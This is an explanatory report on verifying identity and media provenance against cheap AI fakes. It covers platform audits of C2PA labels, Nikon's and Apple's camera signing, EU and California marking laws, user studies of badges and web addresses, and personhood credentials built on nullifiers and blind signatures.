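In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its C2PA record named OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to eight social platforms with their default settings. The Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to open, which said "Altered or synthetic content" but did not mention AI.

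One video can't show how often platforms fail. But this one was an easy case because it carried a valid record from a well-known company, and several of the platforms' owners sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator, the publication behind the Bluesky audit described earlier, ran a larger test at about the same time. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

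In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test on the same five platforms, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before, and Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently. IPTC (2026), the press industry body whose standard tag Meta uses to mark AI images, worked out why many labels were still missing:

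| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | It read C2PA records but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | It read the tag and OpenAI's records, but not Google's more complex ones |
| YouTube | About 50% | It caught everything from OpenAI but missed Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | It missed Meta's tag, among other failures |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | It seemed to read the tag but not C2PA records |

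LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Much of the problem was therefore that companies write and read different formats, which they could fix without better AI detection. IPTC recommends that every AI company write both kinds of mark. IPTC has an interest in promoting its own tag, but its advice fits the results.

Even a perfect score would have limited value against impersonators, because the audit used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output. Indicator notes that malicious users can choose tools that don't mark theirs. The audit therefore tested AI pictures like those an honest user would make, which are likely to be easier to label than a fraudster's.

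*Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a later study in which the company Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. It flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use. Resemble AI sells detection software, and the count depends on its detector's accuracy. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of genuine files, nearly a third of the flags would be mistakes, but that would still leave about 2,300 AI files without a disclosure.

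### When a camera signs a false picture

On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) launched a service that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could combine a signed picture and an unsigned one, then sign the result as authentic. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. It did not describe the problem, but PetaPixel wrote in *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) that Horshack's discovery was almost certainly the reason.

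Later that month Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. It had little choice because the flaw had existed since the launch, and a valid signature from that period could not distinguish a real photograph from a false one. The revocation also hurt honest photographers, because the credentials on their genuine pictures no longer counted as proof, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

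Even after revocation, other checking sites kept accepting Horshack's falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revoking a certificate only works if the checking software looks up whether the certificate is still valid. PetaPixel reached the same conclusion in the headline of its 2025 article, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*.

The camera's software passed along a picture that had not come entirely through the lens, and the camera signed it. Nobody had to break the signature scheme or steal a key. Better image generators don't create such flaws, but they give attackers more convincing pictures to use when exploiting them.

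Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, tries to close this gap by signing earlier. In a special mode, the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's other software can handle them. Apple's servers later check that signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. All these pictures carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't use it to link two of them to one phone. Apple can revoke fraudulent images without identifying the photographer.

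Apple also uses its own signed time stamps to date photographs, because a phone's owner could change the phone's clock. The phone collects a time stamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and requests another after the photograph. If the last one before the picture came at 14:02 and the next at 14:05, the photographer must have taken it between those times. A phone without a connection gets the second time stamp later, which leaves a wider gap.

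Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable approach yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality. He runs the human rights group WITNESS, which has built similar tools for over a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. But someone can still photograph a screen showing an AI image. The sensor will give that photo a valid signature, so viewers will see a certified picture of an event that never happened.

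Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same objection. Apple analyses the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that its technical paper does not specify whether this includes checking for photographed screens. Other secure camera apps have long done so.

This seems to me too important to leave unspecified.

An attacker can photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen, and both the screen and the picture cost almost nothing. Unless a capture device can reliably recognise screens, its provenance records can't fully guard against cheap AI fakes, however well the device protects its key.

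### Who attaches and reads records now

Support is growing but uneven. Google's Pixel camera app writes C2PA records, while Apple uses its own system, which works only on its newest Pro models and only when the photographer turns it on. Sony and Nikon belong to C2PA, but Nikon suspended its service and promised to announce when it would resume.

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024 and later added them to Sora videos. Google attaches them too. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta's AI tool did not seem to be adding them.

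TikTok, previously an ordinary member, announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music* reported in October that YouTube is extending its labels to AI-generated songs. Twitter was a member of C2PA until Musk bought the company. Membership is a poor guide to what a platform does, though, since platforms owned by leading members removed the provenance record from the Post's video.

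### What the law requires

Marking AI-generated content was largely voluntary until August 2026. The EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text it generates in a form that software can read, such as a watermark or metadata. People who use AI professionally to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Some companies may have missed this because the EU postponed the Act's better-known rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. AI systems already on the market had an extension to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* (2026). The European Commission has published practical steps for complying in a code of practice that Addleshaw Goddard (2026)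 describes as voluntary.

California is introducing its rules in three stages:

| Start | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool to check for it |
| 1 January 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Let users inspect provenance data, and don't knowingly remove it where keeping it is feasible |
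| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed a hidden disclosure by default in what new devices capture |

California changed its rules for AI providers on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) says they now apply to small providers as well as those with over a million users. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, but the hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

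The platform rule directly addresses what the Post found. As described in GovBuddy's *AB 2713*, it covers only knowing removal and data that follows a widely adopted standard, which leaves platforms some room for excuses. C2PA should qualify as such a standard, so a platform that still discards C2PA records in January will need to argue that it could not feasibly keep them.

The 2028 rule could do more to make a missing record informative, because a larger share of genuine files would have records. The change will be slow because the rule covers only devices first produced for sale in California from 2028, and people keep phones and cameras for years.

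None of these laws can make a fraudster comply. Someone who runs a downloaded AI model on their own computer may be able to turn off the marking. California requires a provider to act within 72 hours if it knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its system to break the rules, but the provider doesn't have to check for such modifications. This requirement may work against a company selling an unmarked image generator, but it won't do much about someone cloning a finance director's voice at home.

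## Whether people notice and understand identity signals

A domain name, badge or provenance label protects readers only if they see it, know what it means and act on it. Most experiments probably overstate how well these signals work, because someone answering questions about a web page examines it more closely than someone who wants to log in and pay a bill.

### Do people see the signal?

Browsers used to show a company's legal name and country beside the web address if the company had bought an Extended Validation certificate. The issuer spent days or weeks checking the company before issuing the certificate. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether showing this information helped users. The researchers all worked at Google, which makes Chrome.

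In one survey, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a screenshot of a PayPal or HSBC login page and rated how comfortable they would be logging in. Some versions showed the wrong country code, as if a company of the same name in Russia or Mexico ran the site. This attack is realistic because a researcher had already obtained a certificate for a second "Stripe, Inc.", registered in a different US state from the payments company. At most 8% of the people who explained their rating in any version mentioned the wrong code. Comfort ratings did not differ detectably between versions.

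People did little better with web addresses. Another 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. When the survey asked them to identify the website, 85% said Google and only 13% got it right. Some may have thought the question was about the logo. But most also said they would feel comfortable logging in, and none of the seven ways of displaying the address made a detectable difference. One participant who felt very comfortable explained, "Because the URL looks like a Google page should." Domain handles are likely to have the same problem, because readers have to interpret them in the same way.

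Badges are somewhat easier to spot. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, showed 2,041 Americans one invented tweet each, with Twitter's blue check, the words "Verified account" or neither. After answering several questions about the tweet, participants saw two versions of it and either chose the one they had seen before or answered "unsure". Of those shown the check, 52.9% chose correctly, compared with 63% of those shown the words. Some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, and people scrolling through a feed probably notice less than participants who had just answered questions about the tweet.

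### Do people know what it means?

In 2018, when Vaidya and colleagues ran that study, most people understood the blue check. Asked to define it in their own words, 74.3% of participants correctly said that Twitter had confirmed who owned the account. Only 5.9% thought it marked a more trustworthy source.

Then Twitter began selling the check. In January 2023, *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) asked 299 Americans which of a list of possible requirements an account had to meet to get one. While 57% knew that the check required payment, 52% wrongly believed that Twitter confirmed the holder's identity. The mistake is understandable, because vetted accounts still had the same mark. Respondents understood the newer colours less well, with 80% not knowing what a gold check meant and 87% not knowing what a grey one meant.

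Xiao and colleagues also tracked 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a blue check after the change. They suggest that promoters were exploiting the public's confusion. That is plausible, but Elon Musk's admirers were also more likely to gain one, and some cryptocurrency promoters may simply have been his fans.

Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, surveyed 1,600 Americans later in 2023. Each participant explained in their own words how accounts got a badge on either Twitter or Facebook:

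| What participants mentioned | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| The platform confirms who the user is | 25.1% | 54.2% |
| The user pays | 56.0% | 10.4% |
| They did not know | 7.6% | 17.2% |

By then both platforms charged for badges, but only Facebook required an identity document. People mostly understood Twitter's change, which had received heavy news coverage, but not Facebook's. The 25.1% is not directly comparable with the earlier 52%, because people select more items from a list than they think of unprompted.

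Provenance displays raise a different problem, because people confuse whether a picture's editing record is intact with whether the picture is genuine. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain used a mock Twitter feed with clickable editing histories. Participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.11 out of 5 on average, but several took a coloured warning about a damaged record to mean that the picture was fake.

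### Do people act on it?

The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from a field experiment by Thompson and colleagues on people using the web as usual. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of users of its main release and still showed it to another 1%. Each group contained millions of people.

Hiding the name barely changed how people used the sites. Users submitted 43.49 forms per 100 visits to the affected sites when the name was hidden and 43.45 when it was visible. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, they accepted 55.9% of the time without the name and 55.5% with it. Among 20 popular sites, one had clearly fewer visits with the name hidden, 14.3 per user instead of 18.6, but this may have been natural variation in browsing. People opened the browser's site information panel more often when the name was visible, possibly because they clicked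 the large label by accident.

The experiment simulated a perfect copy of a website that lacked only the company name. It does not show how people would react if the web address were also obviously wrong, in which case the missing name might add to their suspicion. It also could not detect some precautions, such as using a throwaway password.

These experiments informed Google and Mozilla's decision, announced in 2019, to remove company names from the address bar. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) objected that consumers need to know who is asking for their passwords and card numbers. That is true, but the experiments suggest that few consumers were learning this from the address bar. The certificate industry also had an interest in keeping the names there.

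According to *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026), EU rules oblige browsers to display website identities again, this time with governments overseeing the certification. Mozilla's main objection was that governments would force browsers to trust certain certificates. Even if that problem is solved, the new display will help only if people give it more attention than they gave the old one.

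Badges had just as little effect on whether people believed a tweet. Vaidya and colleagues asked participants whether they would act on a tweet, for example by avoiding a restaurant after a bad review. Of those who saw a blue check, 53.1% said they were more likely to act, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no badge. The odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), so the true effect could be zero. Vraga and Edgerly also found that the check did not affect credibility, according to George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019).

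That is partly good news, since a badge verifies an account's name and not the content of a restaurant review. But the accounts belonged to invented strangers, so participants learned very little from knowing that the accounts were authentic. A badge should matter more when two accounts use the same name.

Powers and colleagues showed participants two contradictory posts, only one of them from an account with a badge. In one version, both accounts claimed to be the same police department and disagreed about whether there was a bomb threat. Across all versions, 43.9% of participants thought the account with the badge was more likely to be right, 24.1% thought the other was, and the rest thought either could be right.

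The participants then described how verification worked, read an invented verification policy and chose again. This time 78.0% favoured the account with the badge when the policy required government ID, and 72.0% did when it required only a phone number or email address. Drawing attention to the badge apparently mattered much more than what the badge proved. An impostor could exploit this by buying a badge and warning followers to ignore any account without one.

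Provenance displays changed what participants believed, sometimes in the wrong direction. Feng and colleagues had participants rate nine images and videos, first without editing histories and then with them. When the history revealed that a deceptive picture combined several others, belief in the associated claim fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale. But among participants who saw an honest news photograph with a record marked "invalid", belief fell 1.16 points further than among those who saw the same photograph without the warning. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could therefore damage its record and repost it.

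Before the second round, participants saw a diagram showing where to click, and a couple said they would otherwise have missed the icon. Real users will not get that help every time they open an app.

Most people are more likely to see a short label such as "AI-generated" than a full editing history. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested such a label on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw it on an article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Studies summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) suggest that plain AI labels do little to stop people from engaging with misleading posts, and that labels warning of possible harm work better.

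### What labels do to unlabelled posts

Labelling some posts can make the others look more trustworthy. When the labels are fact-checks, psychologists call this the implied truth effect, because readers assume that an unlabelled post has passed a fact-check. With AI labels, readers may assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine and that the claim beside it is true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels for AI-generated images with 1,354 participants, who judged news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. The labels caused both mistakes even when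 they were accurate. For example, a real photograph of a flood correctly carries no AI label, even if the post gives the wrong location for the flood.

Explaining a labelling policy to people may not prevent the implied truth effect, which persisted after such an explanation in an earlier experiment cited by *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). The paper also describes a study in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles, some presented as AI-written. The AI attribution reduced trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mix of human and AI profiles. Contrast between items seems to matter, so experiments that show each person a single post could miss the effect.

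Other evidence suggests that the effect is small or can even reverse. In the study by Feng and colleagues, pictures with an intact record gained only 0.08 points of trust when other pictures in the feed carried warnings. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more suspicious of all videos, including authentic ones. These results may be compatible, because a general warning gives viewers no way to tell real videos from fake ones, so they doubt everything, whereas labels on individual posts seem to show them which ones to doubt.

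Taking reassurance from a missing label is dangerous, because labelling some AI pictures can make the unlabelled ones slightly more likely to be fraudulent. Suppose a platform hosts 100 pictures, of which 90 are photographs, nine are AI pictures whose makers aren't hiding anything, and one is a fraudster's fake made with a tool that leaves no mark. If the platform labels six of the nine, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls from 10 in 100 to 4 in 94, but the chance that it is the fraudster's rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 94.

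### Checks that software enforces

Thompson and colleagues recommend relying less on signs that users must notice and more on warnings that interrupt them. For example, when an address looks suspiciously like a famous one, a browser could show a full-page warning that is hard to miss, though users could still dismiss it.

Software can also make the decision for people. A Google passkey would not have worked on the fake login page at tinyurl.com, even for the 85% who thought the page was Google's. Readers also don't have to notice anything when a mail server rejects a forged message or Bluesky's moderators remove an impostor.

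Software can enforce an identity check only when it can determine the correct result. A passkey won't work on the wrong site because its owner created it on the right one. Someone who sees a columnist's account for the first time has no earlier contact to compare it with, so a badge may be the best help available. A newspaper can refuse pictures from its own photographers if they lack a valid camera record, but a social network can't apply that rule to everyone because most genuine pictures have no such record.

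Attackers can also avoid an enforced check by contacting the victim through another channel. Suppose a company's accountant logs in with a passkey and normally receives payment instructions signed with the finance director's key. A fraudster phones her using a clone of the director's voice, says the system is down and asks for an urgent transfer. The passkey and signature checks still work, but they don't cover phone calls. Training her to insist on a signature would help, but the company would again depend on her attention while someone is rushing her.

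A better defence would be for the bank to refuse any transfer to a new recipient until the director's key has signed it. Even if the fraudster convinced the accountant, the accountant could not send the money alone.

That doesn't help people who are spending their own money. If the fraudster instead phones the director's father, imitates her voice and begs for help, the father can log in to his real bank with his own passkey and send his savings. The bank can delay the transfer or question him, but he is the genuine customer and wants to pay. He could discover the fraud by hanging up and calling his daughter's usual number, if he thinks of it.

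## How a personhood credential limits one person to a fixed number of accounts

A website can refuse someone a second account only if it can tell that two applicants are the same person. Doing this reliably takes a central authority, except under conditions that no large system is likely to meet. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved this for computer networks.

### Why somebody has to do the counting

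Douceur considered a computer that knows other computers only through their messages. Two of those computers can prove to it directly that they are separate only by doing something one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so an attacker with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 participants. Unless all the computers are tested at the same time, the attacker can also solve one puzzle after another and collect any number of identities.

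Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one person from holding many identities. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, attackers who already hold ten accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even one attacker with a weak computer can get multiple identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker could show a different identity to each group of ten, pass each group's tests in turn and end up with 100 accepted identities.

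The theorem is about computers, but it also helps explain why AI undermines tests of people. One person can concentrate on only one live test at a time, so people used to have roughly equal resources for passing these tests, but someone running a thousand AI agents has far more.

Some systems implicitly depend on a central authority. Douceur's examples include a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, which coordinates those addresses. He warned that an apparently unrelated change in how addresses are allocated could break such a system's security. Phone verification similarly relies on mobile operators, although they never promised to give each person only one number.

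A website therefore needs a central party to count people. The site can do this itself by collecting passports or face scans, or it can rely on an outside issuer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes, however, that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets exactly one identity.

### What the credential promises

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential system by two requirements:

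- Each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential.
- The holder has a separate pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can connect these pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person can hold credentials from several. Adler and colleagues see advantages in several issuers, because people can choose what evidence to provide, such as a government document or a biometric scan.

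Some of the paper's 32 authors worked for companies that build this kind of AI or could profit from a defence against it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the digital identity company SpruceID, and a16z crypto, which invests in cryptocurrency businesses. Others came from universities including Oxford, Harvard and MIT. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also co-founded World, which issues personhood credentials after scanning people's eyes. But the paper doesn't endorse any particular design, and one of its examples is a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number.

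A legal identity check can also limit accounts, because a site can recognize a repeated name or number, but it reveals who the person is. Estonia's national identity card, for example, lets people sign contracts online, where the other party needs to know who signed. An age proof can hide the holder's name, but one adult may be able to use it for a thousand accounts. Bot detection is meant to identify accounts operated by programs, but a personhood credential doesn't show whether a program is operating an account.

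The limit also makes bans more effective. An anonymous forum that allows one account per credential can keep out an abusive member without knowing who they are, because that person can't open another account with the same credential.

### From enrolment to a refused account

Suppose a woman wants to join a forum that allows one account per person. In a typical design, the process has six steps:

1. She shows the issuer some evidence of who she is, such as a passport or an eye scan.
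2. The issuer searches its records to make sure that she has not enrolled before.
3. Her phone generates a long random number, the secret, and the issuer signs a disguised form of it. The issuer never sees the secret itself.
4. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a hash of the secret and the forum's name. The result is a code called a nullifier.
5. The phone sends the nullifier with a zero-knowledge proof that a trusted issuer signed her secret and that the nullifier comes from that secret and this forum's name.
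6. The forum checks the proof and opens an account if it has not seen the nullifier before.

If she applies again a year later, her phone produces the same nullifier and the forum rejects the application. On a dating site, her phone produces a nullifier that looks unrelated to the forum's, because the site name is different. The issuer can't calculate either nullifier because it doesn't have the secret.

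To allow each person two accounts, the software can include a counter in the hash input, so that each person has one nullifier for counter value 1 and another for 2. The proof must then also show that the counter is 1 or 2.

The duplicate check in step 2 gets harder as more people enrol. To use invented figures, if two different people's eye scans match once in a billion comparisons, an issuer that checks a newcomer against ten million earlier scans has about a 1% chance of finding a false match. Any biometric issuer has to balance turning away honest newcomers against letting some people enrol twice.

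A lost phone can also weaken the limit. If the woman enrols again with a new secret, her nullifiers change, and she can open a second account on every site she already uses. The issuer can cancel her old credential, but the sites cannot tell which accounts she opened with it. Restoring the old secret from a backup keeps her nullifiers the same, but a thief might try to steal the backup.

### Proving something without revealing it

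A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In a small example, a phone proves to a site that it stores the secret number 7. The site has the numbers 2, 23 and 13, where 13 is the remainder when 2 to the power of 7 is divided by 23.

1. The phone picks a random number, 5, and sends 9, the remainder when 2 to the power of 5 is divided by 23.
2. The site picks a random number, 3, and sends it to the phone.
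3. The phone computes 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 and sends 4, the remainder after dividing by 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when divided by 23.)
4. The site computes 2 to the power of 4, which is 16. It also multiplies 9 by 13 to the power of 3 and divides by 23. The remainder is again 16, so it accepts the proof.

A phone without the 7 could prepare for one possible choice by the site, but it has to send its first number before the site sends its choice. In this example, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of having prepared for the right one. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible.

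The exchange consists of the numbers 9, 3 and 4. Anyone could have made up such a set by choosing the 3 and the 4 first and then calculating the 9 to fit. The site therefore learns nothing about the secret from the exchange that it could not have worked out alone.

The 13 in this example would identify the phone on every site. A personhood credential therefore needs a longer proof that also hides such numbers, and phones can already compute similar proofs. Porcelli reports that Longfellow, a published system, can prove in under a second that a phone holds a valid government credential. But Longfellow has to disclose at least one fact from the credential, and it doesn't produce nullifiers, so sites can't yet use it to count accounts.

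### Tokens that the issuer signs blind

Blind signatures, an older technique that uses no zero-knowledge proofs, let someone sign a number without seeing it. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed them in the early 1980s as a way to make untraceable payments. Suppose an issuer now holds the small RSA key from the finance director's example, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7, and a phone needs a signature on the token 4.

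1. The phone picks a random number, 2, raises it to the power of 3 and multiplies the token by the result: 4 × 8 = 32.
2. The issuer raises 32 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder happens to be 32 again.
3. The phone divides this by its random number: 32 / 2 = 16.

Signing 4 directly with the director's key also gives 16, so any site can check the signature in the usual way. The issuer saw only 32, so it won't recognise 4 or 16 when the phone spends the token.

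In Porcelli's proposal, an issuer checks that someone holds a government identity record and signs k tokens for them in each period, such as a month. The person's browser spends one token per visit, and the site refuses any token it has seen before. The browser accepts only signatures that match a published key, because a dishonest issuer could otherwise use a different key for each person and recognise their tokens later. The issuer might still learn something from timing if someone collected tokens just before a visit, so browsers normally collect them in advance.

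Cloudflare and Apple already use the underlying technology, Privacy Pass, to let devices skip CAPTCHAs. Its tokens show that a device is genuine or that someone solved a challenge, but not that a distinct person is behind the request.

Blind-signed tokens are better suited to reading a site than to holding a lasting account on it. Two tokens from the same person look unrelated, even on one site, so the site cannot recognise a returning visitor or keep out a banned one who has tokens left. If a site opened a permanent account for each token, someone with two tokens a month could collect 24 accounts in a year. Porcelli accepts that comments and votes would need a lasting pseudonym on each site, which nullifiers provide.

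The issuer also cannot limit how many tokens a person uses on each site, because it doesn't see where the tokens are used. Someone who visits ten sites a day needs about 300 tokens a month, and could use all 300 on a single site. A limit low enough to stop sockpuppets would leave ordinary readers without enough tokens. Nullifiers avoid this conflict, because they let a person have one account on each of a thousand sites but not a second account on any of them.

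### How an issuer can tell people apart

The cryptography only preserves a count that somebody has already made. There are several ways to make that count, and AI affects them differently:

| Evidence | How it reveals a duplicate | What cheap AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World) | The issuer compares a new scan with earlier ones | Little, if people must attend in person and the scanner is secure |
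| Government identity (EU wallet) | The state keeps one identity record per person | Little, unless the state enrols people by video or photograph |
| Social graph (SybilGuard) | Fake accounts have few connections to real people | AI can befriend many real people |
| Simultaneous tests (Idena) | One person can't take two tests at once | AI can take many tests at once |
| Scarce relationship (PACT and MoLE) | A company vouches for each customer account | Little, but attackers can open or buy accounts |

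SybilGuard, an academic design from 2006, assumes that an attacker can freely connect fake accounts to each other but must persuade a real person to accept each connection to the rest of the network. AI makes that persuasion much easier. Idena relied on tests that everyone took at the same time. This addresses the timing problem in Douceur's proof, but it still assumes that nobody can do the work of several people. Participants could also rent out their keys.

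Iris scans and state registers withstand AI impersonation better, but both require people to trust a powerful organisation, and biometrics raise further objections. Porcelli prefers state registers because they already exist, whereas World and Idena each had to enrol people from scratch.

In June 2026, Mozilla announced PACT, a plan to build anonymous credentials into web browsers. Its underlying protocols, MoLE, let someone prove a relationship that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that such a relationship costs an attacker no more than it costs an ordinary user. If a ten-cent phone number is enough to get a credential, the credential also costs ten cents. A service could make credentials harder for attackers to get by vouching only for customers who have paid for several years.

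MoLE can also use a government document as evidence, but its draft nullifier depends on the credential and the time period, not the site. Someone who used two sites in the same period would show both the same nullifier. Porcelli points out that sites could then recognise the same person elsewhere, unless each person used only one site per period. Adding the site's name to the calculation would fix this.

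*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines personhood credentials from trusted authorities with relationship credentials that people issue to each other. A relationship credential might record that two people have met or worked together. Someone could then prove that they are a distinct person with a good reputation, without revealing who they are or who vouched for them.

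The framework also defines precisely what such a system should achieve. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a hypothetical service that counts people perfectly and reveals nothing it shouldn't, then construct protocols intended to be as secure. Designers can test their own systems against this standard, which the broad definition by Adler and colleagues doesn't provide. But sockpuppets could issue relationship credentials to each other, so the authorities still have to count people correctly.

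### What happens when a site accepts several issuers

A site can accept credentials from several issuers so that more people can join. But someone who qualifies with more than one of them can then open more accounts. If a site accepts m issuers and issuer i allows each person k_i identities, the number N that one person can use there is limited by

N ≤ k_1 + k_2 + … + k_m.

If a site accepts credentials from three issuers, and each issuer allows a person two identities, one person can have six accounts on that site. An operation would need credentials from at least 1,667 people to run 10,000 sockpuppets there. If the site accepted only one issuer, with a limit of one identity per person, the operation would need 10,000 people.

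Porcelli derived this bound for separate visits within one period. It also applies to lasting accounts if the nullifiers never change. If the nullifiers include the date and change every month, the site has to close old accounts or ask their owners to verify again. Otherwise, one person could create up to six more accounts each month.

Many people may not reach the maximum of six. If the three issuers are national governments, few people will qualify with all of them. The site could lower the maximum by accepting only one issuer, but that would exclude everyone who qualifies only with the others.

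A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can open only if every issuer the site accepts is honest. An issuer that ignores its own limit can give one person a thousand credentials, however careful the other issuers are.

The limit works only if each person has just one pseudonym with each issuer. In Porcelli's design, the person's wallet app creates a pseudonym for the issuer, which counts tokens against it instead of keeping a list of names. Someone with five pseudonyms with one issuer could therefore collect five times the allowed number of tokens.

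### Why EU wallets do not yet enforce the limit

The EU requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents and an identity record signed by the state. Each record must be unique within the issuing country, which makes the wallet a promising basis for personhood credentials. According to a European Commission discussion paper cited by Porcelli, holding such a record is enough to indicate that someone is human, as long as a limit prevents reuse.

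From 24 December 2026, a forum must register before asking visitors' wallets for this proof, as must any other organisation that requests data from wallets. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallets and hand out tokens, and reads the rules to mean that sites checking only the tokens need not register. The EU's age-verification system already uses a similar arrangement.

The wallet's pseudonyms are a harder problem. Wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each organisation, but the current design also lets a user hold several with the same organisation, and delete and replace them. Nothing links a pseudonym to the identity record presented with it, so if an issuer allows two tokens per pseudonym, someone can present the same record under five pseudonyms and collect ten tokens. A single phone can also hold more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms.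 The pseudonyms are based on WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, and like passkeys they cannot be used to count people.

The issuer could count identity records instead, because it can recognise a record that a wallet has already presented in the ordinary way. But this relies on a privacy flaw that the EU may reduce by giving each wallet a batch of single-use copies of the record. The issuer would then see a different copy each time and could no longer tell that the copies belonged to one person.

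A better solution would be for the wallet to calculate the pseudonym from the person's identity record and the organisation's name. If the person deleted the pseudonym, the wallet would then produce the same one again. The pseudonym would also have to be the same across all of the person's wallets. According to Porcelli, researchers have published ways to do this and the Commission has discussed it as a defence against troll farms. The EU's technical framework lists such a limit as a requirement and describes it as necessary in the long run, but no wallet release includes one.

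### Which countries have a wallet

EU member states must provide a digital wallet by 24 December 2026, two years after the first detailed rules took effect. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so and that the other 24 would miss the deadline.

*Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker last updated on 26 October, also counted three wallets in production, in Denmark, France and Italy. All three were still waiting for formal notification to the EU. Denmark's app could verify age and identity but did not yet have all the functions of an EU wallet.

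The Latvian official Gatis Ozols was more pessimistic in early December, saying practically no country would meet the deadline. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the Commission was still working on certification requirements. Both assessments can be right if Ozols meant certified wallets and the other count included apps people could already use. By that stricter standard, it seems no country had met the deadline by early December.

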